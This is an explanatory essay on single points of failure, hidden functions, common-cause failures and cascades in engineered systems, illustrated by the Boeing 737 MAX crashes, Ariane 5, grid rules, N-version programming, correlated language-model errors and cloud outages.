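# Single points of failure, hidden functions and cascading failures in automated systems

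## What are single points of failure, hidden functions and cascades?

Airliners, power grids and cloud computing services have many parts that depend on one another, and engineers try to build them so that losing one part does little harm. A *single point of failure* is a part whose failure alone stops the whole system or makes it dangerous. A *hidden function* is something a component does, or must do when called on, that normal operation does not reveal. In a *cascading failure*, each failure causes further failures or makes them more likely. Investigators closely documented two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner that involved all three.

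### The 737 MAX

The MAX carried larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) was high. Boeing countered this partly with a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could bring the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the logic. MCAS acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle exceeded a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS commanded another nose-down movement five seconds later.

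Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack (AOA) sensors, one on either side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, examines how that came about. The sensors sit outside the aircraft near the nose, where birds and airport jetways hit them. CNN, cited in the report, counted at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues by email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures". Boeing delivered the aircraft with MCAS still relying on one sensor at a time, although the version on its tanker for the US Air Force used at least two.

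The airlines' pilots did not know that MCAS existed. On 30 March 2016 Boeing's programme managers approved a redesign of MCAS that let it act at lower speeds and move the stabilizer by as much as 2.5 degrees, up from 0.6. Later that morning Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to let Boeing take MCAS out of the flight crew manual. An FAA official who had not heard of the redesign agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not determine whether the chief technical pilot had heard of the redesign.

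On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. According to the NTSB, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off during take-off, and the airspeed and altitude on his side disagreed with those on the other side. Once the flaps were up, the flight-control software MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and the crew corrected it. After the crew briefly extended the flaps again, MCAS issued more than 20 further nose-down commands in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few. All 189 people aboard died. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, some 59 degrees above the right one, and a similar sequence killed 157 people.

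The false reading that started the Lion Air sequence came from a refurbished sensor with a large error. In the Ethiopian case, the NTSB later concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor and broken off its vane. The two unrelated faults had the same result, as one would expect when everything depends on one part.

An accident that starts at a single point of failure can still have several causes. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash described a scenario that began with a single sensor failure, but it also listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). The role of the pilots' ignorance of MCAS also differed between the two crashes. Boeing had sent information about MCAS to all operators of the MAX four months before the Ethiopian crash, so the NTSB called the Ethiopian investigators' finding on missing documentation misleading.

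### Hidden functions and hidden failures

The term "hidden function" comes from reliability-centred maintenance, a method of planning upkeep that developed in the airline industry. It means a function whose loss operators would not notice during normal work. For example, they would not notice that a standby pump had failed while the main pump was running. A *hidden failure* is a failure of a backup or safeguard that goes unnoticed because nothing has yet needed it. It stays hidden until a test or an emergency exposes it, so longer intervals between tests can leave it undetected for longer.

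One example is the MAX's AOA Disagree alert, which should have warned crews when the two sensors gave different readings. Boeing had certified it as a standard feature, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that it did not work on the vast majority of the fleet. When the sensors agreed, crews would have seen no alert whether or not it worked, so an ordinary flight could not reveal the fault. Boeing knew about the fault and kept delivering aircraft without telling the FAA or the pilots.

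Here the term "hidden function" also covers behaviour that nobody knew a component had. MCAS is only a partial example, because its designers knew what it did but its pilots did not. A function can be fully documented within one company and still be hidden from the people who have to react when it goes wrong.

A *latent defect* is a design or software fault that has no effect until particular conditions occur. MCAS's dependence on one sensor was a latent defect, and the MAX carried passengers for seventeen months before its first fatal crash. A *hidden interaction* is an effect of one function on another that no design document or test has recorded. On the MAX, the faulty sensor triggered alarms as well as MCAS, and the alarms probably made it harder for the crews to recognize what MCAS was doing. Boeing's simulator tests could not have shown this because they reproduced MCAS's stabilizer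 movement but not the sensor failure, so the test pilots did not experience the stick shaker or the airspeed and altitude warnings. The NTSB did not find those effects in the stabilizer safety assessment it reviewed, either.

### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

Engineers look for single points of failure by drawing a *fault tree*. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top, lists what could cause it below, and then does the same for each cause. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them would be enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must all happen together. The branches end in basic events, such as a false sensor reading, whose probability someone can measure or estimate. A companion method, failure modes and effects analysis, instead starts with each possible failure and traces its consequences.

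A *cut set* is any group of basic events that together produce the top event. It is a *minimal cut set* if removing any member leaves a group that no longer produces the top event. A single point of failure is a minimal cut set with one member.

Take as the top event T "MCAS pushes the nose down when it should not". Let A be a falsely high reading from the sensor in use, and X a software fault that commands the movement by itself. In the original design either is enough:

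T = A OR X

The minimal cut sets are {A} and {X}, which makes two single points of failure. Now suppose that MCAS acts only when both sensors read high, and let L and R be false high readings from the left and right sensors:

T = (L AND R) OR X

The minimal cut sets are now {L, R} and {X}. The second sensor has removed one single point of failure, but X remains one. After the crashes, Boeing began changing MCAS to rely on both sensors.

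Whether the sensor counts as a single point of failure depends on which event the analyst puts at the top of the fault tree. If that event is the loss of the aircraft, the tree must also include the crew's response, because a bad reading destroys the aircraft only if the pilots also fail to counter MCAS (failure C). The minimal cut set becomes {A, C}, so the sensor is no longer a single point of failure in the analysis.

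In its safety assessment, Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a grade below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would recognize the movement and correct it promptly. That grade did not require redundant features such as a second sensor, so Boeing relied on the pilots as the backup.

The evidence that C was unlikely was weak. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Three airline crews later faced the real fault, and only one of them landed safely, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. Three flights are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they cast doubt on the assumption that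 crews would correct the fault promptly. The bad sensor also set off the alarms, so A made C more likely. The cut set had two members, but the second gave much less protection than it appears to in the diagram.

### Parts in series and in parallel

*Redundancy* means having more than one part able to do the same job. Its appeal is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose a system has three parts, which work with probabilities r₁, r₂ and r₃. If the system needs all of them, engineers say the parts are in series, and the system works with probability

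r₁ × r₂ × r₃

If any one part is sufficient, the parts are in parallel. The system then fails only when all three fail, so it works with probability

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)

Suppose three parts each work 99% of the time. In series, they form a system that works 0.99³ of the time, or 97.0%, which is worse than any single part. In parallel, they form a system that works 1 − 0.01³ of the time, or 99.9999%. The series system is down about 3% of the time and the parallel system a millionth of the time, a ratio of roughly 30,000 to one. The series system has three minimal cut sets of one part each, and the parallel system has one minimal cut set containing all three parts.

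The figure of 99.9999% comes from multiplying 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, which is valid only if the parts fail independently, meaning that the failure of one doesn't make the others more likely to fail. If one cause can disable all three parts together, the figure falls back towards the 99% of a single part.

### Common causes and cascades

In a *common-cause failure*, several parts fail from one shared cause, such as a fault in the same software or power supply, without causing each other to fail. It is easy to confuse with a cascade, in which one failure causes another, because in both cases many things go wrong at nearly the same time.

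Both occurred on the MAX. The false angle-of-attack reading set off the stick shaker, corrupted the captain's airspeed and altitude readings, and triggered MCAS. These effects had a common cause in the sensor, and none of them caused the others. Switching off the stick shaker, for example, would not have corrected the altitude reading.

The MCAS command set off a cascade, as the NTSB's reconstruction of the Ethiopian flight shows. The first nose-down movement left the aircraft out of balance, and the captain only partly corrected it. A second came five seconds after his correction. The crew then cut power to the stabilizer motor, which stopped MCAS, but the aircraft was still out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder picked up two short electric movements of the stabilizer, consistent with the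 crew having restored the power. Five seconds later MCAS acted again, and the nose went down.

To tell a cascade from a common-cause failure, an engineer can ask what would happen if the connection between the failed parts were cut. Cutting it would stop a cascade but make no difference to a common-cause failure. The answer can depend on where the analysis begins. The sensor is itself a part, so someone who starts from the bird strike could call the whole Ethiopian sequence a cascade, while someone who asks why four things went wrong in the cockpit at once will look for the common cause. A barrier between parts helps against a cascade, but protecting against a common-cause failure requires parts that do not share the cause.

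### Keeping a failure local

The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. The captain noticed the stabilizer moving by itself and used two switches to disconnect its motor. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again. The crew then flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the stabilizer by hand. The switches acted as a *containment boundary*, a physical or logical division meant to stop a failure on one side from reaching the other, but this one took effect only when someone thought to use it. The rest of the flight was an example of *graceful degradation*, which means continuing with reduced service when a part fails.

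*Failover* is the automatic transfer of work from a failed part to a substitute. MCAS had none. It alternated between the two sensors from flight to flight, but routinely rather than in response to a fault. It also lacked a *guard*, a simpler part that checks a component's output and can block or replace it. A few lines of code that blocked MCAS when the two sensors disagreed would have served as one.

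MCAS followed written rules, so an engineer who knew them could ask in 2015 whether one bad sensor would make it act wrongly. A *learned component*, such as an image classifier or a language model, is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, so engineers have no comparable set of rules to read. An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools and acting on other systems, so a mistake at one step can carry into the next or cause a fault in somebody else's system.

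## Why do backups fail together?

A second angle-of-attack sensor would have protected the 737 MAX only against faults that affected just one sensor. Every backup has the same kind of limit. Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and electricity supply all require systems to survive the loss of any one part, but they deal differently with the chance that several parts will fail at once.

### Rules against single failures

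For airliners, the rule is section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness regulations, whose current text appears in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024). A "catastrophic" failure condition, one that would cause multiple deaths, must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure. Because of the second requirement, a manufacturer can't win approval by arguing that a critical part rarely breaks. Under the accompanying guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), designers are to assume that any one component will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is. The only exceptions are failures that any experienced person would agree would not occur, and designers may not use probabilities to make that case.

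The guidance treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Two sensors therefore count as one part until the manufacturer shows that a fire, a fluid leak, a loss of power or a maintenance mistake would not disable both. But the ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions. Boeing had classified an unintended MCAS activation as "major", and major conditions only have to be "remote", which means roughly that most aircraft of the type will never experience one.

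The 2024 revision also limits hidden failures, which the FAA calls latent failures. These limits apply when two failures together would be catastrophic and either could go unnoticed for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that adding further protection is impractical, and that once one part has failed unnoticed, the chance of catastrophe is still remote. The probabilities of the hidden failures must total no more than 1 in 1,000.

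The *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, an appendix to the regulations of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), require that no single failure can disable the system that detects reactor accidents and starts the emergency response. Multiple failures caused by one occurrence count as a single failure. The criteria also require two independent ways of controlling the nuclear reaction, with different design principles. Yet their introduction lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters that need further work, and the criteria allow a plant's two connections to the grid to share a switchyard.

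The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, reviewed the single-failure criterion in its *Draft Commission Paper on "Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion"* (2005). It concluded that searching for the worst single failure had generally led to robust designs, but that redundancy alone did not always deal with common causes, failures of support systems or several human errors together. The NRC had already added separate rules for some of these gaps, including one for station blackout, in which a plant loses both its outside power and its emergency generators. Some plants have an extra power source for that case, and the NRC requires it to have "minimum potential for common mode failure" with the normal supply.

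Power engineers call their version the N-1 rule. A grid with N major elements must keep working after it loses any one of them. In North America, the rule is part of *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). After the loss of one generator, line or transformer, the grid must stay stable and its equipment must stay within its limits. With narrow exceptions, only customers served directly by the failed element may lose power.

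Planners must also study the loss of two lines that hang on the same towers. They may cut off other customers in that case, but the failure must not cascade. They may also cut off other customers after two separate losses if operators had time to adjust the grid in between. If the second loss comes before any adjustment, the standard classes the two losses together as an extreme event, and planners only have to assess its effects.

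For years the standard placed less emphasis on the equipment that disconnects a faulty line. Le and Kidney's *TPL-001-5.1 P5 Contingencies and Auditor Expectations* lists three significant disturbances between 2004 and 2008 that NERC attributed to single points of failure. Since July 2023 the standard has covered parts such as a substation's only DC supply or only communication system, according to MRO, a regional reliability organization. Grid companies had until July 2025 to plan how to correct the weaknesses they found, according to MRO's Texas counterpart, Texas RE (2024).

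### The beta factor

Engineers often estimate the effect of common causes with the *beta-factor model*, which Karl Fleming introduced for nuclear plants in 1975. Take two identical units, each of which fails with probability p when needed. The model divides each unit's failures into a share β that also disables the other unit and a share 1 − β that affects one unit alone:

p = βp + (1 − β)p

The pair can then fail in two ways. Either a shared cause disables both units, with probability βp, or each unit fails for its own reasons, with probability [(1 − β)p]². Ignoring the tiny overlap between the two:

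P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

If each of two units fails with probability p = 0.01, and a fraction β = 0.1 of those failures have a shared cause that disables both, the probability that both fail is about 0.0011. Shared causes contribute 0.001 and separate failures contribute 0.000081. Two independent units would both fail with probability 0.0001, so the shared causes make losing both units about eleven times as likely.

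Adding more units of the same kind hardly helps, if a shared cause disables them all:

| Units | All fail, β = 0 | All fail, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |

Shared causes account for a larger share of joint failures as the individual parts become more reliable. FAA guidance puts "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion per flight hour. If two units each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion, a tenth of that limit. If 1% of their failures have a shared cause, the probability rises to about one in ten million, a hundred times the limit.

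β is hard to estimate because shared failures are so rare that a single operator may never see enough of them. O'Connor and Mosleh's *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment* describes a widely used relative of the beta-factor model that takes its ratios from an NRC database of past common-cause failures. Past data can still leave out causes specific to one site. *Common Cause Failures* (2005), a set of lecture notes on data centres, lists bad fuel, lost cooling and faulty maintenance procedures among the possible causes. Two backup generators that run on the same contaminated fuel have a β close to one for that fault, even if generators elsewhere have performed well.

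### Ariane 5 flight 501

Backups that run identical software also fail together, because the same input triggers the same mistake in every copy. The European rocket Ariane 5 measured its position and movement with two inertial reference systems that had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it, ready to take over.

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket behaved normally for about 36 seconds. Both units then failed almost simultaneously, according to *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the official inquiry. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the failures to a single number conversion. The software tried to convert a 64-bit number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can hold no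 value above 32,767. The number was too large and the software had no handling for that error, so the processor shut down, as its specification required.

The backup failed first. The active unit failed within 72 milliseconds for the same reason, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. To correct a deviation that had not happened, the main computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces began tearing off its boosters, and it destroyed itself at an altitude of about 3,700 metres.

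The faulty calculation belonged to a function that aligned the inertial system before launch. On Ariane 5 it had no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. The designers had carried it over from Ariane 4, where leaving it on allowed a quick restart if controllers halted the countdown at the last moment. Ariane 4 gained horizontal speed much more slowly, so the number had always fitted. The programmers had protected only four of seven similar conversions, partly to limit the load on the processor. Testing the units with Ariane 5's trajectory would have exposed the fault, but nobody had done so.

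Shutting down a faulty processor and switching to a spare makes sense if the fault is a random hardware failure, because the spare probably doesn't have the same fault. Lions and the board criticized the programme for designing mainly against random hardware failures. A second copy of the same software gave no protection against a software error. A barrier between the two units wouldn't have helped either, because neither unit caused the other to fail.

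### The Dallas outage of 2025

Even physically separate backups can fail together if nobody checks that they work. On 19 September 2025 the FAA stopped flights at Dallas-Fort Worth International and Dallas Love Field for about five hours. The FAA said that a data service from the telecommunications company Frontier had failed several times, cutting off the centre that handles air traffic around the two airports. It also said that the contractor L3Harris had failed to make sure that the system's redundancies worked (CBS News, *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop at Dallas*).

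The FAA told American Airlines that the trouble began with two cut fibre-optic cables, which affected both the primary and the secondary data paths for radar, radio and computer systems, according to a letter from the airline's chief operating officer, David Seymour. Controllers found another way to release flights, but it was extremely slow. American cancelled more than 530 flights that Friday and another 160 by Saturday morning. Overnight repairs only partly succeeded, and a second outage on Saturday stopped flights for less than 30 minutes.

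The FAA blamed outdated infrastructure, which may explain why the service was fragile or slow to repair, but new cables would also have failed if both had been cut. The accounts don't establish whether one event cut both cables or the first cut went unrepaired until the second. If one event cut both, the cables shared a cause of failure, and separate routes would have helped. If the first cut went unrepaired, the backup had already been lost to a hidden failure, and regular tests of each path would have found it. The nuclear criteria require that kind of test for reactor protection systems so that operators can discover a loss of redundancy.

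### Do independently written programs fail independently?

Ariane 5's copies shared a mistake. One way to guard against this is *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the software separately and the system uses the output that most of their programs agree on. It gives its full benefit only if the programs fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification without working together. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers accepted a program only if it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with a reference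 program's.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, only about 126 such inputs would be expected, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

Diversity still reduced failures. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. According to the experiment's failure counts, a majority vote among three programs would fail on about 37 in a million on average, 19 times fewer. If the failures had been independent, it would have failed on about one in a million. In terms of the beta-factor model, when one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input about 2% of the time. Even this small overlap accounts for most of the voting system's failures.

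Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming, and his colleagues objected strongly that the experiment did not follow their development process. Critics also pointed out that the programmers were students, the program was small and the acceptance test was light. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested one claim, that versions fail independently, and had never concluded that the method was useless. Their reply seems right. The objections mainly showed how much the result might vary between projects. Professional teams on a larger project might well have a lower rate of shared failures, but a safety calculation that multiplies the failure probabilities together still needs evidence of independence.

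Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already offered an explanation, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two programs written separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs:

P(one fails) = E[θ]

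P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the probability that both programs would fail on an input if their failures were independent. The variance of θ is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice two programs fail together more often than independence predicts. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input, and that neither fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.1% of inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million, but under these assumptions both fail on one in 10,000.

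The programmers in this model never communicate, and they don't have to make the same mistake for their programs to fail together. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined the faults in the 27 programs and found that different mistakes could cause failures on the same inputs. They also concluded that using different programming languages would not have helped much. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to teams that use different methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. To get that benefit, a designer has to choose methods with different weaknesses, because keeping the teams apart is not enough.

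### Are different AI models better substitutes?

Two language models may also fail together when a company uses one to check or replace the other. Different companies often train their models on overlapping data and with similar methods. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) suggests using the idea of common-mode failure, in which systems fail in the same way at the same time, to judge how strong the guards around AI models are.

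*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

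A shared wrong answer is worse for a voting system than a shared failure. When three models are wrong in different ways, the user can tell from their disagreement that something is wrong, but when two make the same mistake, they outvote a third that is right.

Raw agreement can mislead, however, because two good models will often agree simply by both being right. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure of the form

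κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Two such models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on about 81% of them, so 81% agreement counts as no similarity. Even with this correction, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

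Both studies rely heavily on multiple-choice questions and tested models weaker than today's, so their results don't give a β for two models that write code or run a business process. Part of the correlation may also come from hard or badly written questions, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would predict, but real work also contains hard cases, so the correlation still matters. A second model can still catch many errors, but the improvement has to be estimated by measuring how often both models fail together on the task in hand, because multiplying their error rates will make the pair look safer than it is.

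### Shared providers

Two models that make quite different errors can still become unavailable at the same time. On 2 June 2026, a worldwide outage of Anthropic's Claude models affected the company's programming interface and its coding tool. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) called dependence on one such vendor a single point of failure. It said a second model could serve as a backup, but warned that different models give different outputs, so a company would have to keep testing its system with each of them. It also suggested running the same model with another host.

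A second host and a second model protect against different failures. A second host keeps the model available if the first host fails, but it reproduces the model's mistakes. A second model may avoid some of those mistakes, but if both models depend on the same cloud or network provider, both will be unavailable when that provider fails. The customer may not know about this single point of failure.

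The Business Index's newsletter article *Why One Cloud Outage Could Take Down Every AI Company at Once* (September 2026) claimed that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had all gone down on the same day for the same reason. A newsletter is weak evidence of a shared cause, which only incident reports from the companies could establish. A better-documented case occurred on 18 November 2025, when Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had a major outage and users could not reach ChatGPT, Claude and many other services. Cloudflare attributed the outage to a bot-detection configuration file that had grown past a limit in its software. A customer who kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost access to both, although neither company's models had failed.

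### When redundancy makes matters worse

A backup needs a mechanism to detect the failure and switch over, and that mechanism can fail too. If it fails with probability s and takes the whole system down with it, the earlier pair of units fails with probability of about 0.0011 + s. A single unit fails with probability 0.01, so it is more reliable than the pair once s exceeds about 0.009. Even if the switch works, the backup may not be able to carry the full load.

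Redundancy can also reduce one danger while increasing another. Suppose two sensors each give a false alarm 1% of the time, and either can trigger an emergency action. Compared with a single sensor, the chance of a missed emergency falls, but the chance of a false activation rises to almost 2% if the false alarms are independent. Requiring both sensors to agree has the opposite effect. False activation was the greater danger for MCAS, so it made sense to require agreement.

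The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) extended the argument to people in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, an article about guards at nuclear facilities. He described three ways extra protection can backfire. One is that more parts bring more faults, including some that defeat the whole system. If each guard has a 0.1% chance of being willing to help thieves, a force of 100 has almost a 10% chance of including at least one such guard. An added part may also cause the accident itself. At the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966, a metal plate that designers had added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

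The second is shirking, in which each person does less because others are also on watch. The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risk because they believe a backup protects them. Before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986, the company that made its booster rockets argued that a second rubber seal would hold if the first did not. The cold impaired both seals, and seven people died. Examples like these show that the mechanisms are real, but not how often the harm exceeds the benefit. Safety records also rarely include the accidents a backup prevented.

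NRC staff used models of nuclear plants to calculate how redundancy in different systems affected the expected frequency of damage to the reactor core. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, reported that the effect varied by a factor of about 100. Removing redundancy greatly increased the risk for some systems and made virtually no difference for others. The models depend on their own assumptions about common causes of failure, but the results suggest that requiring the same redundancy everywhere wastes some of it.

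*Optimum number of single points of failure* argues more generally that, because backups cost money and add weight or complexity, a designer should keep moving money between parts until no further move would reduce the expected harm. Some single points of failure will then remain, because removing them would cost more than it is worth. The answer depends on the stakes, and the essay recommends N-version programming for air traffic control but not for a computer game. The aviation rule is stricter about catastrophic failures and doesn't let a designer leave one dependent on a single part, even if a backup would be expensive. This strictness is practical because estimates of very small probabilities are unreliable and a manufacturer has an interest in making those probabilities look small.

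Where designers are free to choose, lowering β can reduce the risk of total failure more than adding another unit. In the earlier example, adding a third identical unit lowers the probability of total failure from 0.00108 to 0.00100. Keeping two units and halving β to 0.05, perhaps by giving them separate power supplies or different software, lowers it to 0.00059.

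## How does a local failure spread through a whole system?

Separate power supplies or different software make it less likely that one cause will disable every backup, but they don't stop one failed part from bringing down the next. In computer systems, failures spread mainly in three ways. The surviving parts take on the failed part's work and become overloaded, a service stops because one it depends on has stopped, or retries and queues keep a system down after the original problem has gone. All three contributed to the outage that disrupted Microsoft's email service for almost 24 hours in November 2026.

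### Work moves to the surviving parts

Suppose ten servers share their work evenly and each runs at 85% of its capacity. If one fails, the other nine take over its work and rise to 94%. If a second fails, the remaining eight would have to run at 106%, so all of them are overloaded. Each one that then fails leaves more work for the others.

If a fraction f of the servers is missing and the rest share the work evenly, then

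load on each remaining server = normal load / (1 − f)

If 10% of the servers in a group fail and the rest share the load equally, each remaining server carries 1.11 times its normal load. If half fail, each carries double its normal load. A group that normally runs at 85% of capacity can therefore lose up to 15% of its servers before the rest are overloaded.

Electricity grids can fail in the same way. When a power line disconnects, its current immediately shifts to other lines, and protective equipment may disconnect those too if they carry too much. The N-1 rule requires grid companies to keep enough spare capacity for the first loss. Data centres have more options because software controls where each request goes. It can send requests to another server or use *load shedding*, which means rejecting some requests so that the rest still get an answer.

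Hochstein (2026), in *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*, observes from his reading of incident reports that many major outages involve some component reaching a limit. The limit doesn't have to be processing power. He worries most about databases, because an overloaded one is hard to diagnose and recover.

### A service stops when one it needs stops

An online shop can't take orders if its payment service is down, even if the shop's own servers are working. Adding more servers wouldn't help, because they would all need the same payment service.

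A service that becomes slow can do as much damage as one that stops. Suppose the shop can handle 200 requests at a time and each normally takes a tenth of a second, so it can serve 2,000 per second. If the payment service slows down and each request takes ten seconds, the shop can serve only 20 per second. Its processors are almost idle, but all 200 places are filled by requests waiting for the payment service. Anything that depends on the shop must wait too. Programmers limit this damage with timeouts, after which the shop drops a request and frees its place.

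Recovery tools can also depend on the parts of a system that have failed. During a regional outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud on 23 July 2026, an automated system detected that network devices had failed and tried several times to restore them. The attempts failed because the system relied on the same data-centre connections that the failure had disrupted, according to Microsoft's explanation in Hochstein's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026). A tool like this can work well in smaller incidents and still fail in a larger one, when operators need it most.

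### Retries and queues keep a system down

Some systems stay down after the original fault is gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) calls this a *metastable failure*. A temporary trigger pushes the system into a state where it does little useful work, and a feedback loop keeps it there.

Retries are the simplest example. Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests per second and receives 700, and users' software tries once more whenever an answer takes too long. A network fault then interrupts the service for a few seconds:

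1. The waiting requests time out, and the users' software sends them again.
2. The load rises towards 1,400 requests per second, which is more than the server can handle.
3. Answers arrive after the software has given up on them, so new requests also time out and produce retries.
4. The network recovers, but the load stays near 1,400.

The server is constantly busy, but much of its work goes into answers that come too late. It can recover only if the retries stop or demand falls below 500 requests per second, so that even the doubled load fits within its capacity. Before the fault, it handled 700 requests per second without difficulty.

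Bronson and colleagues call a system vulnerable when it works normally but a trigger could push it into a lasting failure. In the example, the system is vulnerable when demand is between 500 and 1,000. Companies often run systems in this state because keeping more capacity idle is expensive. Bronson and colleagues regard the feedback loop, rather than the trigger, as the root cause because a different trigger could start the same loop.

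When services call one another in a chain, their retries multiply. If three services are between the user and a database and each makes up to three attempts, one user request can become 27 database requests.

A queue can cause trouble even without retries. Suppose a server that can handle 1,000 requests per second receives 900 per second and stops for one minute. It restarts with 54,000 requests waiting. It can clear only 100 of these per second while keeping up with new requests, so it needs nine minutes to clear them all. If it had been receiving 990 per second, it would have needed 99 minutes. If it answers the oldest requests first, and users give up after a few seconds, it will spend most of that time on requests that users have already abandoned.

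A backlog can also start an incident. Before an Azure outage that ended on 1 October 2026, a temporary restriction had held back operating-system updates for a group of network gateways. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) reports that many of the updates resumed within a short period once the restriction expired, causing a surge of restarts and configuration requests. An earlier change had already slowed the shared component that handled those requests.

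Metastable failures are not rare. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang and colleagues (2022) used public incident reports to study 22 of them at 11 organisations. They attributed at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the preceding decade to this pattern, and found that retries were the most common mechanism that kept systems down. Companies choose which incidents to describe in public, so these figures show that the pattern recurs but not what share of all outages it causes.

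### The branching model

A simple model shows how the size of a cascade depends on how easily each failure causes another. Let λ be the average number of further failures that each failure causes directly. One initial failure causes λ more on average, those cause λ² more, and so on. If λ is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + ... = 1 / (1 − λ)

The expected total is 2 when λ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When λ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and a real cascade might end only when someone intervenes or no parts are left to fail.

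Small losses of spare capacity therefore matter most when λ is already close to 1. Suppose a failed server's work moves to ten others, and each has a 9% chance of being too busy to take its share. Then λ is 0.9 and the expected total is 10 failed servers. If the servers become slightly busier and the chance rises to 9.9%, λ becomes 0.99 and the expected total is 100. That rise is less than one percentage point per server, which operators might not notice in daily work.

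Cascades also vary a lot around the average. If the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of random events, about 41% of initial failures cause no others when λ is 0.9. An operator could see many small incidents and wrongly conclude that failures don't spread.

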